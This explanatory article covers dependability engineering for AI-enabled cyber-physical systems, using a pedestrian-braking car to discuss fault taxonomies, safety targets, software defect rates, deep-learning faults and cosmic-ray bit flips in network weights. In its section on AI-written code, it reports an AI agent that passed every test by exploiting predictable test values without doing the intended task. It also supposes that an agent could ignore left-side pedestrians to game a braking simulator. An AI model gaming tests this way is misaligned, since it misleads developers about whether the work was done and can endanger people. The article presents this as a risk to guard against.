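# Systems engineering for AI-enabled cyber-physical systems: how software defects, bit flips, brittleness and missing context combine

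## Neural networks in machines that act on the physical world

A cyber-physical system is a machine, such as a car, aircraft or robot, in which computers sense and control a physical process. Many of these machines now contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. This component is usually a deep neural network that interprets data from cameras and other sensors.

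A machine that uses a neural network to act on the physical world can fail because of an ordinary software defect or because radiation flips a bit in its memory. Its network may also be brittle, performing well on familiar images but badly on slightly different ones. Even when it identifies every object ahead correctly, it may lack the context to predict what is about to happen. Each of these problems has its own research literature, but systems engineers, who treat the machine as a whole, have to deal with all four at once and with the suspicion that they make one another worse.

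### The control loop and a car that brakes for pedestrians

Every cyber-physical system runs a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, perception software turns the measurements into an estimate of what is there, planning software chooses an action, and actuators such as motors or brakes carry it out. The action changes the physical world, and the next measurement picks up the change. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of how such systems fail and recover, writes the loop in three equations:

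xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)  
yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)  
uₖ = π(x̂ₖ, rₖ)

Here xₖ is the true physical state at step k, yₖ the measurement, uₖ the command to the actuators, rₖ the goal, wₖ the disturbances and vₖ the measurement noise. The controller π works from x̂ₖ, an estimate of the state, because it has no direct access to xₖ. A wrong estimate therefore produces a wrong command, which moves the machine and alters every later measurement. Bulusu gives the example of a drone whose gyroscope resonates at a particular pitch. A tone at that pitch biases the measured rotation, the bias passes through the estimator into the controller, and the drone loses its balance.

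The running example is a car with a forward camera. A neural network finds pedestrians in each image, and ordinary software estimates their distance and closing speed and applies the brakes if a collision is near. Twenty manufacturers already fit some kind of automatic emergency braking to nearly every vehicle of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's notice *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Braking for pedestrians is harder. A federal rule will require it on new cars, but in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator proposed to move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the head of the agency explained the proposal by saying the technology "has not progressed as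 much as expected", and that a safety group called the delay unnecessary.

The pedestrian tests in that rule go up to 45 miles per hour, about 20 metres per second. A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs 25 metres to stop from that speed. If someone steps out 30 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 5 metres, which it covers in a quarter of a second. Sensing, perception and planning all have to fit into that time.

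*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated car very similar to this one. Its open-source system, SMIRK, uses a network of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. YOLO divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, proposes boxes that may contain an object, each with a confidence score and a label such as "pedestrian". A last step removes duplicate boxes. We assume that the example car works the same way and ignores any box whose score falls below a set threshold.

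### What a network is and where its behaviour comes from

A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function (replacing negative sums with zero, for instance) and passes the result to the next layer. The first layer receives the brightness values of the pixels, and the last layer produces the boxes and scores. A large network has millions or billions of weights, which together determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

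Training sets the weights. People collect images and mark the pedestrians in them. A program runs the network on these images and computes a loss, a number that grows with every missed object, wrong label and misplaced box. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that training rarely brings the loss to zero. Even a network with zero loss on its training images may do worse on new ones, and the mathematical guarantees that would limit how much worse rely on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

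A conventional component has a written specification, such as "command full braking when the time to collision falls below one second", and an engineer can check the code against it. Nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. The National Academies describe the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples. That is slightly too strong, since Borg and colleagues did write requirements for their network and its data, but such requirements mostly cover how well the network should perform. No document defines the right output for inputs that fall between the examples, and engineers cannot yet find gaps and mistakes by inspecting the network's weights.

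### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, usually following the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which a system stops doing what it is meant to do. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. Many errors are masked, meaning that they never reach the output because the program overwrites the wrong value or doesn't use it. The failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. For example, when a car's neural network misses a pedestrian, the network's failure is a fault in the car, but the car itself has not yet failed.

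Suppose a programmer writes code that pairs each camera image with the latest speed reading but doesn't account for readings that arrive out of order. That defect is the fault, and it stays dormant until a busy processor delivers an old reading late. The system then uses a closing speed that is too low (the error) and sends the brake command too late (the failure).

Cosmic rays come from outside the machine and can flip bits in its memory, and Avižienis and colleagues class them as external, natural faults. When a particle strikes the memory that holds a neural network's weights, it can turn a stored 0 into a 1. The resulting error consists of the altered weight and every value that the network computes from it. In a car that uses the network to detect pedestrians, the error goes unnoticed if it barely changes a pedestrian's confidence score, but the car does not brake if the score drops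 below the threshold.

Brittleness fits the scheme less neatly. Suppose the training images included hardly any people under large umbrellas. The fault is this gap and the weights that resulted from it, and it stays dormant until a person with an umbrella steps out. The error is then a score below the threshold, even though the code and memory are exactly as the engineers left them. Avižienis and colleagues define failure against the system's function, not the written description of that function, so missing the person is a failure even if one argues that the network met its specification because the examples did not cover the case. If a system meets its specification and still does the wrong thing, the specification has a fault.

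Missing context can cause a failure even when the network works correctly. For example, a ball rolls across the road while a child stands at the kerb. The network draws a correct box around the child, but the planning software extrapolates each person's present motion, so it predicts that the child will stay there. The fault is an omission in the design, since nobody required the system to connect balls with children. The error is the wrong prediction, and the failure is that the vehicle starts braking only once the child is in the road.

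Car-industry standards treat these cases separately. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as the software defect and the flipped bit. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, as in the umbrella and ball cases. Borg and colleagues point out that a car can satisfy ISO 26262 and still be dangerous because it perceives its surroundings poorly.

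### Three strategies

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, classify the remedies using a diagram of four system states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. Fault avoidance keeps the system in the OK state through rigorous design and checking. Fault tolerance allows for errors and returns the system to OK before they do harm. Examples include memory that corrects single flipped bits and a radar that detects an obstacle the camera's neural network missed. If fault tolerance is not enough, failure management brings the system to a safe failure, for example by stopping a faulty train. Resilience is recovery from an unsafe failure, for example by revising a signalling system after a crash.

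Automatic braking in a car has no safe state as simple as stopping a train. If the software switches itself off, the driver gets no help, and if it brakes at every uncertain detection, the car behind may hit the braking car.

Makers of aircraft controls rely mainly on fault avoidance. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this cannot work for learned components, because it requires a thorough understanding of how a part operates, which nobody has for a neural network. They would rely mainly on fault tolerance, using guards, which are separate and preferably simpler components that check the network during operation and intervene when something is wrong. They acknowledge that fault tolerance needs requirements clear enough to make errors recognisable, and that a guard for a car usually has to perceive the road too, often with another network. Other researchers try to make the network itself dependable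 through better training and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby see the two approaches as ends of a spectrum and expect cars to need some of both.

### Hazards, operating conditions and assurance

How much effort a failure deserves depends on the harm it can do. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, and risk combines the severity of the harm with its frequency. One way to find hazards is to take each output of the system and ask what happens if it is late, wrong or absent. In the example, a late or absent brake command endangers the pedestrian, and a wrong one, such as full braking when the motorway ahead is clear, endangers the people behind. The same questions apply to remedies, because a second sensor that can veto false alarms can also veto a true one.

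The answers hold only under the conditions set out in the operational design domain, which is the designers' statement of the roads, weather, speeds and so on in which the system is meant to work. For the example car it might read "paved roads, daylight or street lighting, no snow, up to 45 miles per hour". Nothing ensures that the training images cover every situation this statement allows, such as the person with the umbrella. Each image is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are pixel values. The National Academies observe that every image in this space is quite far from every other, so nobody can say exactly where coverage ends.

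Assurance means justifying, with evidence and argument, the claim that dangerous failures will be rarer than a stated bound. Engineers document this justification in an assurance case. Even a modest claim takes a lot of work to justify. Borg and colleagues confined SMIRK to a minimal operational design domain, but the assurance case for its one neural network still drew on 34 items of evidence.

### Where the safety targets come from

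The best-known bound comes from aviation: about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the number to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that the aircraft's systems accounted for roughly a tenth of these, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up the probability of every hazard turned out to be impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

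10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same figure from the wording of the American guidance, under which nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. Together, those aircraft make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each.

The figure applies to one failure condition, not the whole aircraft. Regulators also require that no single failure lead to catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. The FAA says its numbers are not targets for the accident rate.

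Cars have no agreed equivalent of the aviation target. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, and a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby first consider a target roughly ten times better, one death per billion miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which they round up to 10⁻⁷. They doubt the public would accept this target. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, remarked that Germany has some 3,200 road deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. A car 100 or 1,000 times safer than a human driver would need a fatal accident rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is close to the aviation figure or beyond it.

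The car figures count every death, whereas 10⁻⁹ is the allowance for one failure condition out of a hundred. Compared with the 10⁻⁷ that British regulators allowed for all of Concorde's systems together, a tenfold improvement on human drivers already looks respectable. But because Americans drive so much, it would still leave about 4,000 of them dead every year. Much of the dispute is about whether to consider the risk per hour of travel or the yearly toll. Emergency braking complicates the comparison further because a driver is still in charge. If the system misses a pedestrian, it fails to prevent an accident, but if it brakes needlessly, it creates a danger itself. No feasible amount of test driving can confirm rates this low.

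### What the whole-system view adds

A network cannot meet such targets alone. The National Academies compare the 97.0 percent accuracy of a leading network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a required error rate of 10⁻⁹, and conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap. The comparison is rough, because accuracy is measured per photograph and a car takes many images of the same pedestrian. But misses in those images are not independent, because the same umbrella is in all of them. If they were independent, each with a 3 percent chance, ten misses in a row would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, far less than the required rate. The car therefore needs a source of information that fails for different reasons. Choosing that source is a decision about the system, and improving the network's score is no substitute for it.

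Systems engineers start from the target for the whole vehicle, divide it among the parts, and arrange the parts so that an error in one does not spread to the rest. They also look for failures caused by interactions between parts that each work correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby call these system failures, as opposed to component failures, and their examples include the crashes of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX. Bulusu describes a smaller case, in which engineers prove a controller stable at a certain sampling rate, but a task in the operating system overruns and silently delays the samples. A delay of a tenth of a second uses up 2 of the braking car's 5 spare metres but does not change the network's accuracy on stored images. Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK as a complete braking system in the simulator, as well as its network on images, because testing the network alone misses many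 safety violations.

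## Software defects in conventional and deep-learning code

Engineers have counted software defects for decades. They usually summarise the count as defect density:

defect density = defects found ÷ thousands of lines of code

The numerator of this fraction includes only the defects that somebody found, so it depends on how hard people looked as well as on how good the code is. Fenton's *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* lists further problems. Some organisations count every fault they know of, while others count only the failures that users report after release. Different rules for counting lines can change a program's measured size by a factor of up to five. At Hewlett-Packard, several systems with no reported defects after release turned out never to have been used.

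A similar dispute arose over climate models. Researchers found that three of them had far fewer reported defects per line than widely used programs such as the Apache web server, and took this as a sign of quality. The software researcher Derek Jones drew the opposite conclusion, because each climate model runs at roughly one site and nobody knows exactly what its output should be, so few people can notice a mistake. The number of reported defects also depends on how long the software has been in use. *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (Jones, 2025) shows that 58 percent of the fixes developers made to Linux versions after release came more than 200 days after it.

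Defect density also does not account for severity or exposure. It counts a misspelt menu entry the same as a late brake command, and a mistake in code that runs once a year the same as one in code that runs 30 times a second. Averages also hide clusters of defects. Fenton and his colleagues studied a commercial system of 1.7 million lines in which users reported 481 faults in a year, or about 0.3 per thousand lines. Eighty of those faults were in the smallest of its 28 subsystems, which had 4,000 lines and therefore 20 faults per thousand.

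There are ways to estimate how many defects nobody has found yet. McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, describes one that uses two groups of testers working independently on the whole program. Suppose group A finds 400 defects, group B finds 350, and 150 are in both lists. Group B has then found 150/400, or 37.5 percent, of A's defects. If it has found the same share of all defects, the total is

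400 × 350 ÷ 150 ≈ 933

The two groups have found 600 different defects between them, so an estimated 333 remain. But the estimate is too low if both groups find the same easy defects and miss the same hard ones, such as a fault that appears only when two messages arrive in an unusual order.

### Where the commonly quoted rates come from

Many of the defect rates people quote come from McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*. Bugayenko's *Defects Density* quotes the 2004 edition, which gives an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered software. For Microsoft, it gives 10 to 20 defects per thousand lines during in-house testing and 0.5 in the released product. An older version of the passage, still copied online, gives an industry average of 15 to 50.

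People often confuse the defect rate during development with the rate at release. McConnell's 1997 article describes a hypothetical 100,000-line product in which testers find 650 defects before release and users report 50 afterwards. The product has 7 defects per thousand lines over its lifetime, but only 0.5 per thousand lines reach users.

The older passage reprinted in *Bugs per lines of code* (2007) cites a 1992 source for the Microsoft figure. It also reports 0.1 defects per thousand lines for released "cleanroom" software (a method described below) and "0 defects in 500,000 lines" for the space shuttle. The cleanroom figure comes from *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (1990), in which Cobb and Mills promote the method and list a selection of seven projects. The 0.1 figure appears to come from a single commercial product of 80,000 lines, which would mean about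 eight failures.

Cobb and Mills also list the shuttle software, reporting "no defect in any flight". This is a weaker claim than no defects in the code, because a flight runs only some of the paths through a program. Even so, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* records that the computers on the first shuttle failed to synchronise in 1981, which delayed the launch. Lecture notes from Colorado State University (2025) give the shuttle software a defect density of 0.1 and mark the figure as controversial.

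Surveys of defect rates across many projects disagree widely. A survey of 104 projects, reported by eWeek, found 0.15 defects per thousand lines in the first year of use. Its first published result was a fifth of that because the researchers had counted unanswered questions as zeros. The Colorado State notes cite a review of 109 projects with a mean of 7.5 and a median of about 4. The two averages differ by a factor of 50, and differences in what people counted probably explain much of the gap.

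In *Software Safety*, Gerard Holzmann, a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, expects 1 to 10 defects per thousand lines of code to remain after testing with a good process, and 0.1 to 1 with a great one. A rate of 0.5 per thousand lines is therefore a reasonable assumption for carefully written car software, though it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

### Five thousand defects

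Suppose the example car contains ten million lines of code, with 0.5 defects per thousand lines left at release:

10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 defects

Holzmann writes that most such defects are likely to be benign, though one could always be fatal. Old IBM data give an idea of the proportions. Ed Adams traced the failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products to their causes, and Cobb and Mills sorted the results by how often a user would run into each failure. The table applies their percentages to the 5,000 defects.

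| Years of use per failure, for one defect | Share of defects | Number out of 5,000 | Share of the failures users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 1,670 | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 1,410 | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 935 | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 530 | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 260 | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 125 | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 50 | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 20 | 30.0% |

The 70 most troublesome defects cause more than half of failures, and the 3,080 rarest cause about 3 percent. Removing the rare ones may not help, because Adams found that most failures were caused by attempts to fix other failures.

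Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should draw their tests at random from expected use, which finds the most frequent failures first. This makes sense for an office product but is less convincing for emergency braking. A random sample of driving is almost entirely uneventful, so it rarely tests the code that matters most, which runs in the few seconds when someone steps into the road.

A defect that is rare in one car can also appear often across a fleet. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year accumulate 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years of continuous use. A defect that appears once in 5,000 years of use, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, will appear about seven times a year in this fleet. If every appearance killed someone, the defect would account for almost a quarter of a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour and exceed the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ more than twentyfold.

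Most of the 5,000 defects can't kill anyone because they are in the code for the radio, the seats or the screen. If the braking function has 100,000 lines, it would contain 50 defects at the same density. Some defects elsewhere can still affect braking, for example by keeping a shared processor busy so that a speed reading arrives late.

Sources disagree on whether halving the density would halve the dangerous failures. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes how the shuttle's developers used fault density to predict reliability, assuming that the two are proportional. Fenton and Neil, whom Bugayenko quotes, warn against equating fault densities with failure rates and say that the idea fails when tested on data. The assumption is most plausible when one team keeps the same process, kind of program and pattern of use, and it gives no basis for comparing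 a car's software with a word processor's.

### Coding mistakes and wrong requirements

A program can do exactly what its programmers intended and still cause an accident. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, distinguishes the real-world need, the written requirement, the software specification and the code. Pairing a camera image with an old speed reading is a coding mistake. If the requirements do not call for any response to a ball rolling into the road, however, a requirement is missing, and comparing the code with its specification will not reveal the omission.

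FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports an analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems by the British safety regulator HSE. The main cause was inadequate specification in 44 percent of incidents, changes after the system had entered service in 20 percent, and design and implementation in 15 percent, or about five incidents. The analysis dates from 1995, but HSE maintained in *Out of control* (2003) that the findings still applied.

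Spacecraft show a similar pattern. Robyn Lutz studied 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager probes and 122 from Galileo. The most common cause of functional faults was a failure to identify the requirement at all, according to Colyer's (2017) summary of her results in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. More care at the start of a project only partly solves this, because engineers keep discovering requirements after a spacecraft is in operation, as Lutz and Mikulski (2004) report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*.

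Prokop's more recent collection covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. In 40 percent, extra code could have prevented the problem but was missing because nobody had foreseen the situation or written the requirement. Only 16 percent were programming errors in the traditional sense. Prokop acknowledges that the classification is partly subjective, and missing code is easier to identify after an accident. She doubts that a team would have written a requirement for calculations to work across the international date line, where F-22 software failed in 2007, and thinks a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the problem.

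Missing requirements caused more of the recorded incidents than coding mistakes did, but the coding mistakes were no less serious. Prokop attributes 16 percent of the incidents to coding mistakes. In two of these, the Therac-25 radiation machine killed four patients, and a Patriot battery's growing rounding error let a missile reach a barracks, where it killed 28 soldiers.

In 85 percent of Prokop's incidents, the software produced a wrong output rather than stopping. A watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when it stops responding, would not help if a braking system kept running but wrongly reported a clear road.

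### Defects in systems that learn

For a conventional program, a defect is a departure from expected behaviour. Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius (2019), in *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems*, argue that deep learning has no such simple definition because training examples replace the specification. A network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand may have no identifiable defect, and flawless training code may still produce a network that is unfit for its purpose.

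Developers do make identifiable mistakes, however. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) manually analysed 1,059 items from open-source GitHub projects and Stack Overflow questions, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They sorted the faults into five groups: the structure of the network, its input data and the arrays that hold it, the training process, the use of graphics processors, and calls to software libraries. They then surveyed 21 other developers about 15 categories of fault. For 13 of those categories, at least half of the developers had experienced such a fault.

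The interviews revealed kinds of fault that were absent from the online records. This is unsurprising because people tend to file a report when a program crashes, and many training faults only produce a worse network. The taxonomy is good evidence that such faults exist and recur, but it gives no rate per system and can't show how often they cause harm.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) examined 16,851 recorded code changes in two complete open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. They found 499 defects, which they sorted by 13 causes, 20 symptoms and 18 affected components. The most common causes were wrongly implemented algorithms and wrong configurations, both familiar from conventional software. Using neural networks in a car does not remove these older kinds of defect. The sample includes only defects that developers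 noticed and repaired, so it probably contains too few of those that reduce accuracy without causing an obvious failure.

Faults that cause no crash can enter at every step of building the example car's pedestrian detector. If annotators skip people who are half hidden by parked cars, training penalises the network each time it correctly finds such a person. A training program may add mirrored copies of images to enlarge the training set but leave the labelled boxes in their original positions, so that they mark empty road. The camera in the car may deliver its colour channels in a different order from the training images. After a deployment tool rounds the weights to make the network run faster, the network may work well on the daytime images the developers checked but badly at dusk.

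Putting frames from one video in both the training and the test images can hide the other mistakes. The network is then tested on scenes almost identical to ones it was trained on, so its accuracy looks better than it is.

A small preprocessing fault shows how little may be visible in the test score. Suppose the braking software estimates distance from how far below the horizon a person's feet appear in the image:

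distance = focal length × camera height ÷ pixels below the horizon

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.3 metres above the road, the feet of someone 30 metres away appear 43.3 pixels below the horizon. If the deployed software cuts four rows of pixels from the top of each image and nobody corrects the coordinates, everything appears four pixels higher. The software then measures the feet as 39.3 pixels below the horizon and estimates the distance as 33 metres. This error can use up 3 of the 5 metres that the car in the example had to spare before it had to brake.

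The usual accuracy test would not detect this fault. It divides the area shared by the network's box and the correct box by the total area they cover, and commonly accepts any result above 0.5. A person 1.7 metres tall is about 57 pixels high at that distance, so a four-pixel shift still scores 0.87, and the network passes even though the car brakes late. A test with a person standing at a measured distance in front of the real camera would reveal the fault at once.

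### What lines of code can measure in a car with a network

Some engineers argue that defect density is no longer a meaningful measure for deep-learning systems. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) provides much of the case for this view. A network's weights determine its behaviour, so a reviewer cannot judge whether the network is safe by reading the code.

For example, a team might replace 100,000 lines of a car's hand-written image-processing code with a network of ten million weights and 2,000 lines of code to run it. At 0.5 defects per thousand lines, the expected number of defects drops from 50 to 1. This doesn't make the car 50 times safer, because the behaviour that was in the code is now in the weights, which the formula doesn't count. Counting defects per thousand weights would not help either, since a single weight is neither right nor wrong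 by itself. The relevant measure is how often the whole network errs, and in which situations.

But most of the car's software is still conventional. The code that reads the camera, prepares the images, runs the network, estimates distances and commands the brakes has lines and defects like any other code, and the findings of Garcia and colleagues suggest that such defects remain common. Defect density is thus a usable but crude measure for this code, but it does not apply to the network's weights.

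The division is also why testing the code alone is not enough. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Shaw recounts that the company had checked its last code release months before, and that night it sent out only data. A new set of weights is also only data, and it can change a car's behaviour much more than a configuration file can.

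### Rigorous development, static analysis and proof

Makers of critical software have long tried to prevent defects instead of finding them later. In the cleanroom method, programmers don't run their code but argue step by step that each piece meets its specification, and a separate team does the testing. Cobb and Mills report that code written this way needs 2 to 5 fixes per thousand lines in later stages, compared with 10 to 30 when programmers debug their own units.

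Whenever the shuttle's developers found a fault, they removed it, identified its root cause, changed the step in the process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the software for similar faults. According to the National Research Council, about 275 people supported 420,000 lines of flight code and another 1.4 million lines of tools. Few carmakers could afford that much work on ten million lines of code, but carmakers could afford it for the braking function.

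The lowest densities come from projects that also use mathematics. Rogers (2002), in *ANNOUNCE*, cites a figure of 0.04 defects per thousand lines for a system written in Ada. Such results deserve some caution. Spinellis (2008), in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, read a 10,000-line program presented as free of defects and found long stretches of repetition. Renaming a log file would mean changing the name in 17 places. This repetition is not yet a defect, but it makes one likely at the next change, and the extra lines make the defect density look lower.

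Static analysis is a cheaper way to find defects. A tool examines the code without running it and looks for patterns that lead to errors, such as a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. *NASA case study*, from the software company AdaCore, describes the use of static analysis on a NASA satellite ground system with more than eight million lines of code. The tool found 1.18 defects per thousand lines. A typical change request touched 209 lines, so NASA expected 204 more requests to introduce about 51 defects, of which 6, or roughly one in eight, would be urgent. AdaCore has an interest in the result, but the proportion of urgent defects is still informative. Static analysis doesn't take the software's purpose into account, so it cannot find missing requirements.

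Formal proof goes furthest. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe what any check of a program establishes:

E(P, R, M) = pass

Here P is the program, R the written requirements, M a model of the environment where the program will run, and E the evaluator, such as a set of tests. Tests cover only some of the situations that M allows, whereas a proof covers all of them if the proof system is sound. Engineers have produced such proofs for real systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4 and software at Amazon's cloud business.

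A proof cannot establish that R expresses what people want or that M matches the world. Suppose engineers prove that the example car, travelling at 20 metres per second, always stops within 30 metres of detecting a pedestrian. Their model assumes braking at 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so it would hit a pedestrian detected 30 metres ahead even though the proof is valid. The proof also does not apply to pedestrians the network never detects. Proof is most useful for small parts, such as the code that passes the brake command to the actuators, where both the requirement and the environment are simple enough to write down accurately.

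### Code written and checked by AI

AI systems now write and review much of the code that people used to write by hand, and early studies found its quality poor. The National Academies software report cites a study in which about 40 percent of the code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had known types of security weakness. Another study found such weaknesses in 24 to 29 percent of AI-generated code in open-source projects. But the models in the oldest of these studies date from 2021 and 2022, and security weaknesses differ from safety defects, so the percentages are weak evidence about braking code written by an AI agent in late 2026.

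The more lasting difficulty is that an AI agent can pass every test without doing what its developers intended. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent told to speed up a program that stores and retrieves data. It made the program six times faster and passed all the correctness tests. However, the test values were predictable, and the agent's version recomputed them on request instead of storing them. No one had specified that the program must store the data. An agent told to reduce false alarms in a braking simulator could exploit a similar gap. If the simulated pedestrians always came from the right, for instance, it could ignore everyone on the left.

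AI can also help find defects. According to the National Academies, AI tools can review code, write tests and help trace a crash to its cause. This should make coding mistakes easier to remove, and if an agent writes a formal proof, a proof checker can verify it just as it would a person's. Krentsel and colleagues caution that adding AI reviewers does not remove the risk when they all work from the same incomplete requirements. A human reviewer with the same documents has the same problem, but an experienced one may know things that nobody wrote down. Shaw reports that AI tools are good at recovering a program's structure from its code but bad at recovering the reasons behind it.

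Making code easier to write may also lead to more of it. If AI tools halved the number of defects per thousand lines while a car's software tripled in size, the total number of defects would rise by half, from 5,000 to 7,500. Unclear or missing requirements caused more of the recorded incidents than coding mistakes did, so eliminating coding mistakes would still leave much of the danger.

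## Bit flips and other hardware faults in neural networks

Even if a car's code and requirements contained no mistakes, its hardware could change the numbers the code uses. One cause is cosmic rays, which are fast charged particles from the Sun and outside the solar system. When a cosmic ray hits a molecule in the atmosphere, it sets off a shower of other particles, including neutrons, and some of these reach the ground.

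### How a neutron flips a bit

Computer memory stores each bit as an electrical state. Main memory usually stores it as the charge on a tiny capacitor, while the faster memory inside a processor uses a small circuit with two stable states, one for 0 and one for 1.

A neutron carries no charge and usually passes straight through the chip. Occasionally one hits a silicon nucleus and throws out charged fragments. These knock electrons loose along their path, and a nearby transistor collects the freed charge. If it collects enough, the memory cell switches from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Slow neutrons can also flip bits by reacting with boron-10, an isotope found in many chips, according to *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

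*Single Event Effects Mitigation Techniques Report* (Mutuel, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how a single particle can flip several neighbouring bits at once. A particle can also disturb a chip's control circuits, so that the chip stops or produces a burst of errors until someone resets it. Some particles open an unintended path for current, which can burn out the chip unless the power is cut in time.

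A single-event upset is a soft error, meaning the data are wrong but the circuit still works. Writing the correct value again removes the error. However, a program typically loads a network's weights at start-up and only reads them afterwards, so a flipped weight stays wrong for every image until the program reloads it. A permanent fault comes from wear or a manufacturing flaw. For example, a wire stuck at 0 inside the processor can spoil every calculation that uses it, and reloading the weights does not fix the wire.

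Silent data corruption is a wrong result that raises no alarm. It is an outcome rather than a kind of fault, since both upsets and permanent faults can cause it. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with faults that do not affect the output, faults that the hardware corrects, and faults that the hardware reports but cannot correct.

### Altitude and the FIT rate

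The lower atmosphere absorbs most of the particles. Mutuel gives a flux of 13 high-energy neutrons per square centimetre per hour in New York City. The report recommends a cautious design value of 6,000 at 40,000 feet, which is about twice the flux that research flights measured in 1997. Exposure also depends on latitude because the Earth's magnetic field deflects cosmic rays. EASA explains that the polar regions are the most exposed because the field lines there run vertically.

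Engineers state upset rates in FIT ("failures in time"), the number of failures per billion device-hours:

mean hours between upsets = 10⁹ ÷ (FIT rate × number of devices)

A device with a rate of 1,000 FIT has an upset about once in a million hours, or 114 years. Ten thousand such devices running continuously would together have one about every 100 hours. At 40,000 feet, Mutuel's flux figures imply a rate of about 460,000 FIT for a single device, or one upset in 90 days of flight. A million cars with one such device each, driven 300 hours a year near sea level, would together have about 300 upsets a year.

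Error rates vary widely. Mutuel cites up to 50,000 FIT for a chip without protection, compared with 5 to 150 FIT for typical permanent failures. The error rate per bit of main memory fell four- or fivefold with each chip generation, but manufacturers added so many bits that the rate for a whole system stayed about the same.

Upsets are hard to trace because a restart removes the evidence. According to a 1998 estimate, upsets caused about a fifth of the faults in commercial aircraft electronics that technicians could not reproduce. Boeing's radiation laboratory later evaluated the C-17 military transport's electronics and concluded that upsets in unprotected chips might force a restart every 200 to 300 hours.

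### What one flipped bit does to a weight

The effect of a flip depends on what the bit stands for. Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit s, eight bits for an exponent e and 23 bits for a fraction f:

weight = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + f ÷ 2²³)

For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, e is 126 and f is 0. The table shows the effect of flipping a single bit.

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
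|---|---|
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit (worth 128) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Next exponent bit (worth 64) | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit (worth 1) | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

Flipping the top exponent bit raises e from 126 to 254 and multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit adds only 6 × 10⁻⁸.

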